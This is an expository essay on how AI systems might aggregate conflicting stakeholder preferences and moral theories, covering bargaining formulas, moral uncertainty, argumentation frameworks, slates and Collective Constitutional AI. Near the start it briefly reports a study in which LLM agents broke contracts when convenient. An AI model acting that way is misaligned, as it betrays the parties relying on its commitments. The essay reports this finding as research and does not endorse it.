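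The assistant also has to guess what people want and what they would get without a deal. Chloe's story includes two helpful facts: she wants the project to succeed, and the thread contains nothing sensitive. A real assistant might not know what a thread contains before opening it. And if Chloe had secretly accepted a job elsewhere, two years of job security would be worth nothing to her, and she might refuse or ask for something in return.

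People are not very good at such guesses either. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point to research on egocentrism and other limits on people's ability to simulate negotiations in their heads. An AI model's guess may depend more on its training than on the parties. Delegates on the Habermolt site wrote similar opinions when they knew little about their users, and Shao's groups of agents agreed far more often than people did. In virtual bargaining, one model plays every party, so the imagined Chloe may not object when the real one would.

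*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It found that current LLM agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that makes gradual concessions did, and that the agents broke contracts when convenient. Simulating other people's negotiations is a different task, but it also requires judging which terms people would accept and keep.

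As one remedy, Levine and colleagues suggest having separate AI debaters represent the stakeholders and a human committee accept or reject the bargains the debaters reach. Developers could then train models on the accepted bargains. A committee would probably notice that Hank's neighbour never got paid, but it might not know about Chloe's new job.

### Parties who cannot bargain

People get good terms from bargaining when they can withhold something others want, which young children, animals and future people can't do. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* argues that resource-rational contractualism, a theory of human judgement, does not easily explain people's moral views about animals and future generations. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a response to 27 commentaries on the theory, including Lloyd's, says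 that they help to clarify its limitations.

Someone has to decide whose gains an AI system includes in the product. Suppose two farmers would each gain 4 by draining a wetland, and a person born in fifty years would lose 5. If the assistant leaves that person out, it ignores their loss and recommends draining, because the product is 16. If it includes them, draining leaves one party worse off than no deal, so their loss blocks the plan unless the farmers can somehow compensate them.

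A trustee could speak for those who can't speak for themselves, as a parent does for a child, but the trustee then sets the terms. A trustee for a hen on a crowded farm might accept any life slightly better than nothing if her fallback is never having existed, but would reject the farm if her fallback is life in a sanctuary. The hen can't tell us which fallback is right, and the bargaining formula doesn't determine it.

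In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the 2025 proposal, suggest basing a modified version of RRC on impartial deliberation. This would help parties with nothing to offer, because impartial people would consider their interests even without a threat of refusal. It would not settle which rule those people would choose. As Moore and colleagues recount, John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls argued for maximin and Harsanyi for the highest expected value, which is equivalent to maximizing the utilitarian sum when the number of people is fixed.

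## Councils of moral theories and stakeholder norms

An assistant that works out what everyone would agree to has adopted one moral theory, contractualism, which some of the people affected may reject. One person may believe that stealing is always wrong, and another that it is right whenever it saves a life. Their principles often forbid an act without quantifying how bad it is.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, called moral uncertainty, in which one decision-maker is unsure which moral theory is true. Some of them treat the theories as parties who vote or bargain. Computer scientists have designed machines that collect norms from several stakeholders and work out which ones to follow.

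### Weighting theories by credence

The most popular method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each action on how strongly each moral theory supports it. It then multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, which is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, and picks the action with the highest total.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a firefighting robot to show what can go wrong. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the four people who live in the left-hand room are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left-hand room because the expected number of lives saved is higher there. A version of deontology, the family of theories based on duties, requires the robot to save the person who is plainly in danger.

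| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology (credence 0.01) | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −100.99 | **−11.98** |

The robot goes right, although it has 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours going left. Credence in deontology would have to fall below about 1 in 9,000 to change this. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very little credence determines the decision because its stakes are huge. Szabo and colleagues treat credence as the degree to which a society supports a theory, so a view with 1 per cent support would determine what the robot does. But support differs from credence, since an unpopular theory may still be right.

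The result also depends on whether deontology's 10,000 and utilitarianism's 1 are on the same scale. This is the problem of interpersonal comparison again, with theories in place of people. One fix is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation. With only two options, this makes the gap between their scores the same for every theory, so the choice depends only on credence and the robot goes left.

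Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system of this kind from three language models, trained on examples based on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The combined system matched 82.3 per cent of commonsense moral judgements in a test set, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the separate models. The researchers did not test it on moral dilemmas, where the theories would disagree most. Three doctoral students in philosophy reviewed the system, and all said it would not help an expert because it gave no reasons.

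Szabo and colleagues instead propose ranking actions by their median score, weighted by credence, and prove that this rule is never fanatical. The robot would go left, because −1 is better than −2. But when there are only two theories, the median rule always picks the action favoured by the theory with more than half the credence, even if the actions are almost equally good on that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. If this person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, avoiding it seems sensible, but the median rule can't recommend that.

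### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain over many issues and then vote. Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues in return for getting their way on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

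Bostrom added a rule to stop a majority from always getting its first choice. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and another has 40. Each rates its own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 have no reason to accept 0.7 when they can get 1. Under the expected lottery, if each group votes for its own favourite, the expected value is 0.6 for the 60 and 0.4 for the 40, so both groups do better by voting for the compromise.

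*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea and applies it to an example in which Kira is choosing dinner. The table shows what each theory permits her to order.

| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
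| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because many delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This is their judgement rather than a calculation, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory objects.

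They concede that delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice that the lottery never happens. One can assume in a thought experiment that they don't, but a company that gave real stakeholders AI delegates could not assume this. A majority that learned how the system worked would have less reason to compromise.

### Bargaining with credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament's debate with the weighted Nash solution. They apply it to theories instead of people, raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it.

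To apply this to the robot, suppose that the disagreement point is doing nothing, which utilitarianism scores at −3 and deontology at −11,000. (These two numbers are invented, and add up the losses in both rooms.) Going left gives gains of 2 and 1,000, and going right gives gains of 1 and 10,000. The weighted products are

- Left: 2^0.99 × 1,000^0.01 = 2.13
- Right: 1^0.99 × 10,000^0.01 = 1.10

Bargaining sends the robot left, whereas expected choiceworthiness sent it right. The Nash solution needs no common scale for comparing theories, just as it needs none for comparing people. It also gives the same result whether ten similar versions of utilitarianism are counted as ten theories or one, because their exponents add up. The count does matter for someone who follows only the theory they find most credible. If they had 10 per cent credence in egoism and 9 per cent in each of ten versions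 of utilitarianism, they would have to act as an egoist.

The disagreement point is harder to justify in bargaining between moral theories than in ordinary bargaining, because theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing, each theory's worst available score, and a lottery over which theory to follow, but find none uniquely compelling.

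The choice can bring fanaticism back. If doing nothing scored −200 under utilitarianism, the theory's gains would be 199 for the left room and 198 for the right. The products would then be 202 and 206, so the robot would go right. Both rooms would be so much better than doing nothing under utilitarianism that its gains would be nearly equal, and 99 per cent credence in the theory would no longer be enough to decide the result.

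Using each theory's worst available score causes a different problem. In one of their examples, a grant-maker has four applications and is torn between counting the welfare of all animals and counting only that of humans:

| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

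If the credences are equal, the plain product gives the same ranking. Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with 5 × 9 = 45, against zero for cash. Adding the experiment changes the worst scores to −50 and 0, and cash wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585, so an application that nobody would fund changes which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from Pareto-efficient options, which excludes the rat experiment. The same restriction helps versions of expected choiceworthiness that rescale each theory by its spread.

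Their other worry is that the Nash formula doesn't really capture why people want to split their money between causes. Many donors who are torn between two causes want to do this, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that large philanthropists already do something like it. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40 per cent in one that favours animal welfare, and each theory values every extra dollar equally. With the worst outcomes as fallbacks, the formula recommends a 60–40 split. But it gives the same rating to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the lottery.

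### Which decisions to bundle

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can spend $1 million on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The products in the table use fallbacks of −10 for both theories.

| | Utilitarian | Common sense | Average | Product of gains |
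|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 | **9** | **361** |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When Jenny considers both choices together, expected choiceworthiness and bargaining both select the second row. That row follows each theory's preference on the issue that matters more under that theory. If the utilitarian scores were 20 times larger, killing one person would maximize expected choiceworthiness, but the bargaining answer would stay the same.

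But if she takes the choices one at a time, each is between two options with equal credence, and under the Nash formula she should toss a fair coin both times. The two tosses together have an expected score of 0 under both theories, instead of 9. She has a one-in-four chance of both killing someone and funding the cause that is far less important under the utilitarian theory.

Newberry and Ord found the same difficulty in the parliament. Delegates can trade votes only on issues that come up together, so separate sittings can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another series. Putting a whole lifetime of choices into one sitting would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. They recommend using common sense to group decisions. That may be enough for a person, but software needs a definite rule, and its designer could change the outcome by choosing how to divide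 the agenda.

Expected choiceworthiness largely avoids the problem if the choices are morally independent, because the scores add up. Rescaling the theories separately for each choice brings the problem back, because every choice between two options then counts as equally important. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and that the best reason to think otherwise is that bargaining resists fanaticism better. In the abstract of the published paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) called the comparison an open question.

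### The Jiminy Advisor

Stakeholders can also give reasons, and one party's reason may defeat another's without the two being weighed. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents a design based on this idea, now known as the Jiminy Advisor. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a program that submits norms and arguments on the stakeholder's behalf. If all the stakeholders regard some action as ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise, it works out which arguments remain undefeated.

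In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell only the parents, or alert the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

- A, from the parents: smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they have, the house should not alert the police.
- B, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and the police should hear about illegal acts.
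- C, from the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the teenager: if the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it does not count as illegal.
- E, from the house's own observations: the use is recreational.

The program looks for three kinds of conflict. B rebuts A and C because its conclusion contradicts theirs. D undercuts B by blocking the inference from smoking to illegality, without contradicting the claim that the police should hear about illegal acts. E undermines D by contradicting its assumption that the use is medical.

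The program then looks for sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and counter every attack, and keeps those it can't enlarge without breaking either condition. Nothing attacks E, so D fails. A and C both attack B, and B attacks them back, which leaves two sets. The house alerts the police if it chooses the set containing B and E, but not if it chooses the one containing A, C and E. Choosing between whole sets avoids the discursive dilemma, because the house never combines premises from one side with a conclusion from the other.

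Argument alone can't settle this, so the program compares the values behind each set. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. If the program compares the highest value in each set, B's set wins because it includes legality. If it compares the lowest, the sets tie because both include health. If responsibility ranked above legality, comparing the highest values would lead the program not to involve the police.

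Whoever sets the ranking therefore decides the hard cases. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to set it, or users when little can go wrong. They acknowledge that stakeholders may need another round of argument about the ranking. They also note that a party who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage.

The facts can matter as much as the ranking. If the house couldn't tell why the teenager was smoking, nothing would defeat D. B would then fail, and the house would not alert the police, whatever the ranking. So a party who can't change the ranking still has a reason to lie about the facts.

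Unlike Takeshita and colleagues' system, the design can explain its decisions. It can show the parents that it rejected their argument because it accepted B, and that it accepted B because the use was recreational. But Liao and colleagues give only one worked example of the design, and they leave open how families and companies should write down their norms for it.

### Planning under several theories

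Many machines must plan several steps with uncertain results. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that judges each plan in hindsight, under every outcome it could have. An outcome is objectionable under a moral theory if another plan could have ended better and the machine could have expected that plan to do better.

Suppose a company can sell a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it sells the beauty product, one can object that it missed the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, there is no objection, because the risk was worth taking. The method multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it, adds up the results to get the plan's "non-acceptability", and picks the plan with the lowest total. Stakeholders can also rank the theories,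 so that a theory's objections to a plan don't count if a higher-ranked theory favours that plan.

Kolker and colleagues tested the method on a standard dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but she would be at risk if Hal took it. One theory counts only Hal's welfare, another counts only Carla's, and a third forbids stealing.

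| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, plus a ban on stealing | Take the insulin | 0.237 |

The zeros don't mean that everyone is content, because Hal's objections to waiting don't count when Carla's welfare comes first. Under the equal ranking, the decision was close, since taking the insulin raised Hal's expected score by about 1.3 and lowered Carla's by 1.1. In another version, a theory allowed stealing with compensation, and in the chosen plan Hal left the larger of two possible payments.

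The test had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the program solved each version in under a tenth of a second. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially, so they recommend the current method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Compromises that every principle condemns

Critics of such methods can object that a compromise between principles may be wrong according to every one of them. Kira's curry comes close, since it is wrong according to theories with 70 per cent of her credence. The objection applies in full to a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, in which floodwater threatens ten giraffes in shaft A of a mine and twenty canaries in shaft B. A canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's under Singer's utilitarianism and a quarter as much under Kagan's theory.

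| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Both views require the best available option, so on either view it is wrong to block neither shaft and wrong to partly block both, which kills every animal. But blocking neither is second best on both views, while partly blocking both is the worst option. With equal credence in the two views and fallbacks of zero, blocking neither has the highest Nash product, at 128, compared with 100 for blocking either shaft. Blocking B narrowly has the highest expected choiceworthiness, by 12.5 to 12.

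The objection is therefore decisive against dividing resources mechanically, but much weaker against an option that every theory ranks just below its favourite. The Nash formula can't pick the disastrous split, because every theory ranks another available option above it. It can still produce something similar when applied to each decision separately, as Jenny's coin tosses show. The same happens if each theory controls its own share of a budget. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a donor is torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. Half her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, so the effects cancel out. Both theories rank buying malaria nets above this outcome, although neither ranks it first.

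Second-best options are harder to find when a principle is a prohibition. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would kill him but save two strangers. A halfway option might be to dangle his legs over the track, so that he survives and only one stranger dies. A theory that forbids using the man in this way also forbids the halfway option, because it still violates his rights. The insulin planner gave the ban on stealing the same rank as the two welfare theories and then took the insulin, so a stakeholder who believed in the ban would have got nothing from the compromise.

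## Systems that keep disagreement instead of merging it

Almost every method so far produces a single output, which may not show whose preferences were overruled. Some researchers want AI systems to report disagreements without resolving them. They argue mainly that a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and about what, and that merging preferences discards this information.

### Streets that look fine on average

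*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) bases this argument on a study of public space in Montreal. The researchers recruited 35 residents through organisations that serve wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and recent immigrants. Twelve of them rated pictures of 20 streets from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) for accessibility, practicality, aesthetics and inclusivity, first alone and then in discussion groups. Seventeen ranked seven pictures on twelve criteria.

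These are the practicality scores for two of the streets:

| | Site 18 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| LGBTQIA2+ raters | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Older women | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Older men | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Young men | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Young women | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average | **3.23** | 3.15 |
| Lowest group's score | 1.0 | **2.7** |

A planner who looked only at averages would prefer site 18, which got the lowest possible score from the disabled raters, to site 6, which got their highest score. The planner would also see no sign of a problem in site 18's average of 3.23. The separate scores suggest that site 18 has an obstacle that affects only some people, and the city might be able to remove it without making the street worse for everyone else.

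LGBTQIA2+ participants often liked lively streets with flags and other signs of welcome, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding. Discussion resolved some factual disputes, such as whether a street had a ramp, but disputes rooted in identity or culture persisted.

Each group's score comes from only two people, so the study can't establish what disabled or older Montrealers think in general. It is better evidence that merging ratings, whether by averaging or by negotiation, can hide a serious problem. On another street, Rue Commune, the disabled raters gave accessibility 1.0, but the average was 2.47 and the rating listed as the participants' negotiated agreement was 4.0.

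### Giving more weight to whoever disagrees

Mushkani and colleagues propose a procedure called negotiative alignment. Each group has a weight, and the system uses the weights to choose a design. It then looks for groups that still disagree, adjusts the design or the weights, and repeats. A rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution guides this process. LLM agents could speak for the groups.

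So far, the researchers have tested only a small program on the ratings they had already collected. It uses no bargaining rule and no LLMs, and nobody negotiated with it. In each round, it calculates the weighted average score and updates every group's weight:

new weight = ½ × old weight + ½ × (group's distance from the score ÷ all groups' distances added together)

For site 18, each group starts with a weight of one sixth, and the score is 3.23. The disabled raters are 2.23 away from that score, out of a total distance of 4.53, so their weight doubles to 0.33 and the score drops to 2.84. After more rounds, the score settles at 2.89. The score for site 6 rises to 3.27, so the program reverses the order of the two streets.

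That is an improvement, but the formula gives more weight to a group whose ratings are unusual, whether or not the group is badly off. On one street, older men gained the most weight because they liked its appearance more than the other groups did. The formula also encourages strategic misreporting. Suppose five groups rate a street 3 and the sixth honestly rates it 2. If the sixth group claims 1 instead, the score after one round falls by a further 0.33, twice as much as a plain average would.

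The researchers highlight a case in which the program moved the score closer to the one people had reached in discussion. Across all 80 scores in their results, the program moved 31 closer, moved 42 further away and left 7 unchanged. Matching the discussion may not be a good aim anyway, given what happened on Rue Commune. The program also still produces a single number, so a planner who saw only 2.89 would know no more about the obstacle than one who saw 3.23.

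### A slate instead of a statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, whereas the Habermas Machine searches for one statement that the whole group can accept.

The method needs an LLM that can do two things: predict how a given person would rate any statement, and write a statement that a given number of people would rate highly. To represent n people with k statements, it works as follows:

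1. Among the people not yet represented, find the statement that does best by its n/k strongest supporters, judged by the least enthusiastic of them.
2. Add that statement to the slate and assign those n/k people to it.
3. Set them aside, and repeat until the slate has k statements.

Suppose six residents disagree about a street and the slate has room for two statements, so each must speak for three people. To keep the example small, suppose also that there are only three possible statements, which the residents rate from 0 to 6:

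| | Residents 1, 2, 3 | Residents 4, 5, 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6, 6, 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 19 |
| Keep the cars and widen the pavements | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 5 | 22 |
| Make the street pleasant for everyone | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | **24** |

The third-highest ratings are 6, 5 and 4, so the procedure first picks closing the street and sets residents 1, 2 and 3 aside. Among the other three, the third-highest ratings are 0, 5 and 4, so it picks keeping the cars. Everyone now has a statement they rate at least 5. But the slate leaves out the statement with the highest total and the highest minimum, so its reader learns that there are two camps but not what both would accept. That is a small loss here because the missing statement is too vague to act on, but the procedure would also leave out a specific compromise that everyone rated 4.

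### What the guarantee covers

Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. A slate violates this condition if at least n/k people all rate another statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their own assigned statements below that level.

To prove this, suppose such a group exists, and consider the first time the procedure set aside a member of the group. The whole group was still available, so the procedure could have chosen the statement they all liked. The statement it did choose must therefore have done at least as well by everyone it set aside, including that member, who then has no complaint.

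The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than n/k. The two disabled people in Montreal were a sixth of the twelve raters, so the slate would need at least six statements for the guarantee to cover a view that only those two shared. A longer slate protects smaller groups but is harder to read and use.

The word "balanced" matters because a slate can include every view and still mislead. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of a group in which nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that without the balance requirement, two very popular opinions might satisfy the condition on a slate of seven, and the other five could be anything. It adds that a balanced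 slate can still be repetitive.

### Two pilots in the United States

The first pilot, in November 2023, was repetitive in this way. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 people about how far chatbots should personalise their answers, and produced five statements. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements. The researchers then assigned 20 of these people to each statement to maximise the total rating. Of the second sample, 75 per cent said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 per cent said "mostly".

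Four of the five statements were about privacy and control over personal data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. The researchers defend this by noting that 72 of the 100 people in the first sample had raised privacy or user control without prompting. The statements do seem to reflect public opinion fairly, but people largely agree on this topic, so little would have been lost by using a single statement.

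In August 2024, the researchers ran a harder test, on abortion. They surveyed another 100 people and produced five statements: three clearly in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements from 0 to 6, along with five that GPT-4o had written from the same survey answers with a single prompt.

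| | Procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a person's assigned statement | **5.31** | 5.15 |
| People who felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | **84** | 78 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | **1** | 3 |
| Largest group that would all prefer the same statement from the other slate, by the test in the guarantee | **5** | 9 |

A violation would require a group of at least 20 people, and neither slate came close, although the test considered only ten statements. The procedure did slightly better on every measure, but most of the success came from having five statements rather than one. People rated the ten statements only 2.74 on average, so they were happy with their own statement but not with the slate as a whole, and nobody was asked to accept a common policy.

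The guarantee assumes that the LLM makes no mistakes. In the abortion study, its predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the slate alongside statements of their own, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee.

### Word limits and imperfect predictions

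The 2025 successor limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If 80 people share 160 words, each has a claim to two, so a group of 20 has enough for a 40-word statement. The procedure determines the number of statements.

It also shows how the guarantee weakens when the LLM makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β, and the LLM's statements can be up to δ worse than the best possible ones, then members of a large enough group may all end up with statements they rate as much as 2β + δ below one they could have had. With errors of one point each, that is three points on a six-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller shortfall. If the LLM also finds statements with only 80 per cent of the possible supporters, a group must be 25 per cent larger to be guaranteed protection.

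Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, rather than the people who wrote the reviews and comments, scored how well people's assigned statements represented them. GPT-4o had also written the statements. PROSE scored between 3.39 and 3.87 out of 6 and had the highest average on all four datasets. Its lead over simpler methods was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons.

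PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes to produce each slate, which is fine for a public consultation but too slow for a chatbot's reply. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which aims to bring simulated viewpoints into systems that answer users directly, notes that writing statements this way takes many LLM calls.

### Anthropic's public constitution

An experiment in 2023 took the opposite approach and kept only what people had in common. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers removed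 duplicates and unsuitable statements, then kept those with the most support across both groups until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used to train its models, had the same number. The researchers trained one small model on the public list and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as disability and physical appearance.

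Support was calculated as the estimated share of one group that agreed with a statement, multiplied by the share of the other group that did, and the cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other scores 0.77 and passes. One with 99 per cent and 20 per cent scores 0.20 and fails, even if the first group is large enough that most participants agree with the statement.

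*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because the product gives each group something close to a veto. But this near-veto protects only the groups that the software finds. If wheelchair users made up 5 per cent of each group, they could all object to a statement without affecting its score much.

The veto also removed the most contested questions from the list. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two statements that failed for lack of agreement across the groups. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. A slate would probably have included both. The public constitution included neither, so when a user's request sets these values against each other, the trained model's response depends on the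 rest of its training, which the participants never voted on.

How much this matters depends on how divided people are. The median statement scored 0.70, so most had broad support. In a later survey on AI, Anthropic again found that Americans broadly agreed on most questions. They differed mainly in how strongly they felt, which a vote to agree or disagree doesn't record.

### KITA AI and simulated disagreement

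A newer system treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, present a tool for policymakers, designed around needs that United Nations stakeholders had described. It has three main parts:

1. The Agent Builder reads a policy question and creates a set of LLM agents, each with a demographic identity and a system of values.
2. The Debate Engine has the agents propose policies and object to each other's proposals. An agent must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection stands if nobody answers it.
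3. The Report Engine assesses the proposals against several standards, such as different philosophical traditions or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The Debate Engine uses the pattern of attacks between arguments to determine which proposals survive, much as the Jiminy Advisor does. But when argument can't settle a conflict, KITA AI reports the conflict, with the reasons and indicators behind each position, instead of resolving it by ranking values.

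Mayoral-Macau and colleagues propose testing the system by having it reproduce past policy debates, but they report no results. They acknowledge that if the first step misses a stakeholder, later steps can't recover it. They also say that the generated debates carry the biases of the underlying models, and that nobody should treat them as a public consultation.

That last warning is important because the disagreement comes from the agents. They might fail to agree where the real stakeholders would have found a compromise, or agree where real people would not have. Shao's simulated groups made both kinds of error, depending on the task. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) concludes that LLMs follow the procedures of deliberation about as well as people but lack substantive disagreement. A report of non-convergence from KITA AI is therefore weak evidence about what the people concerned think,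 but it is a reason to ask them.

### Somebody still has to choose

The main objection to these systems is that many decisions allow only one outcome. A hospital with one free bed can give it to only one patient, and a lender either approves a loan or doesn't. A chatbot can describe several views of abortion, but when a user asks for help with something that some people consider wrong, it must either help or refuse. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by training different behaviour for different groups of users, but this doesn't work when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether to close a street to cars.

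In such cases, a slate postpones the choice and may leave it to whoever reads the slate. A politician who opposes abortion could quote the one statement against it, a rival could quote the three in favour, and both could claim to have listened to the public. An aggregation rule chosen in advance gives them less freedom. Boehmer and colleagues partly accept this point, saying their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues likewise call KITA AI a support tool, "not a decision procedure".

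A slate of stakeholders' views leaves the choice to whoever receives it. The argument for a slate is much stronger when the recipient is accountable to those stakeholders. Voters can remove an elected council, and a published slate lets them see which views the council rejected. Loan applicants have no such power over a bank, so a bank that received a slate could simply follow its own preferences.

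Most of the examples used against merging are also examples of bad merging. In Montreal, the average put site 18 ahead of site 6, but applying the maximin rule to the groups' scores would have put site 6 far ahead. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) show how to use the proportional veto core to find a single statement that gives minorities some protection. Under this rule, a group with 30 per cent of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of the possible statements. They have tested their method only on artificial preferences, but it gives a group some power over the final choice, which a place on a slate does not.

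However, the city could not have learned from any rule of this kind why site 18 scored so badly or what to build there. To find that out, planners need to see the separate scores and talk with the people who gave them. There may be nothing left to trade off if a ramp solves the problem, but if the dispute is about whether to allow cars at all, the city will still need a decision rule, which residents should know before they give their ratings.
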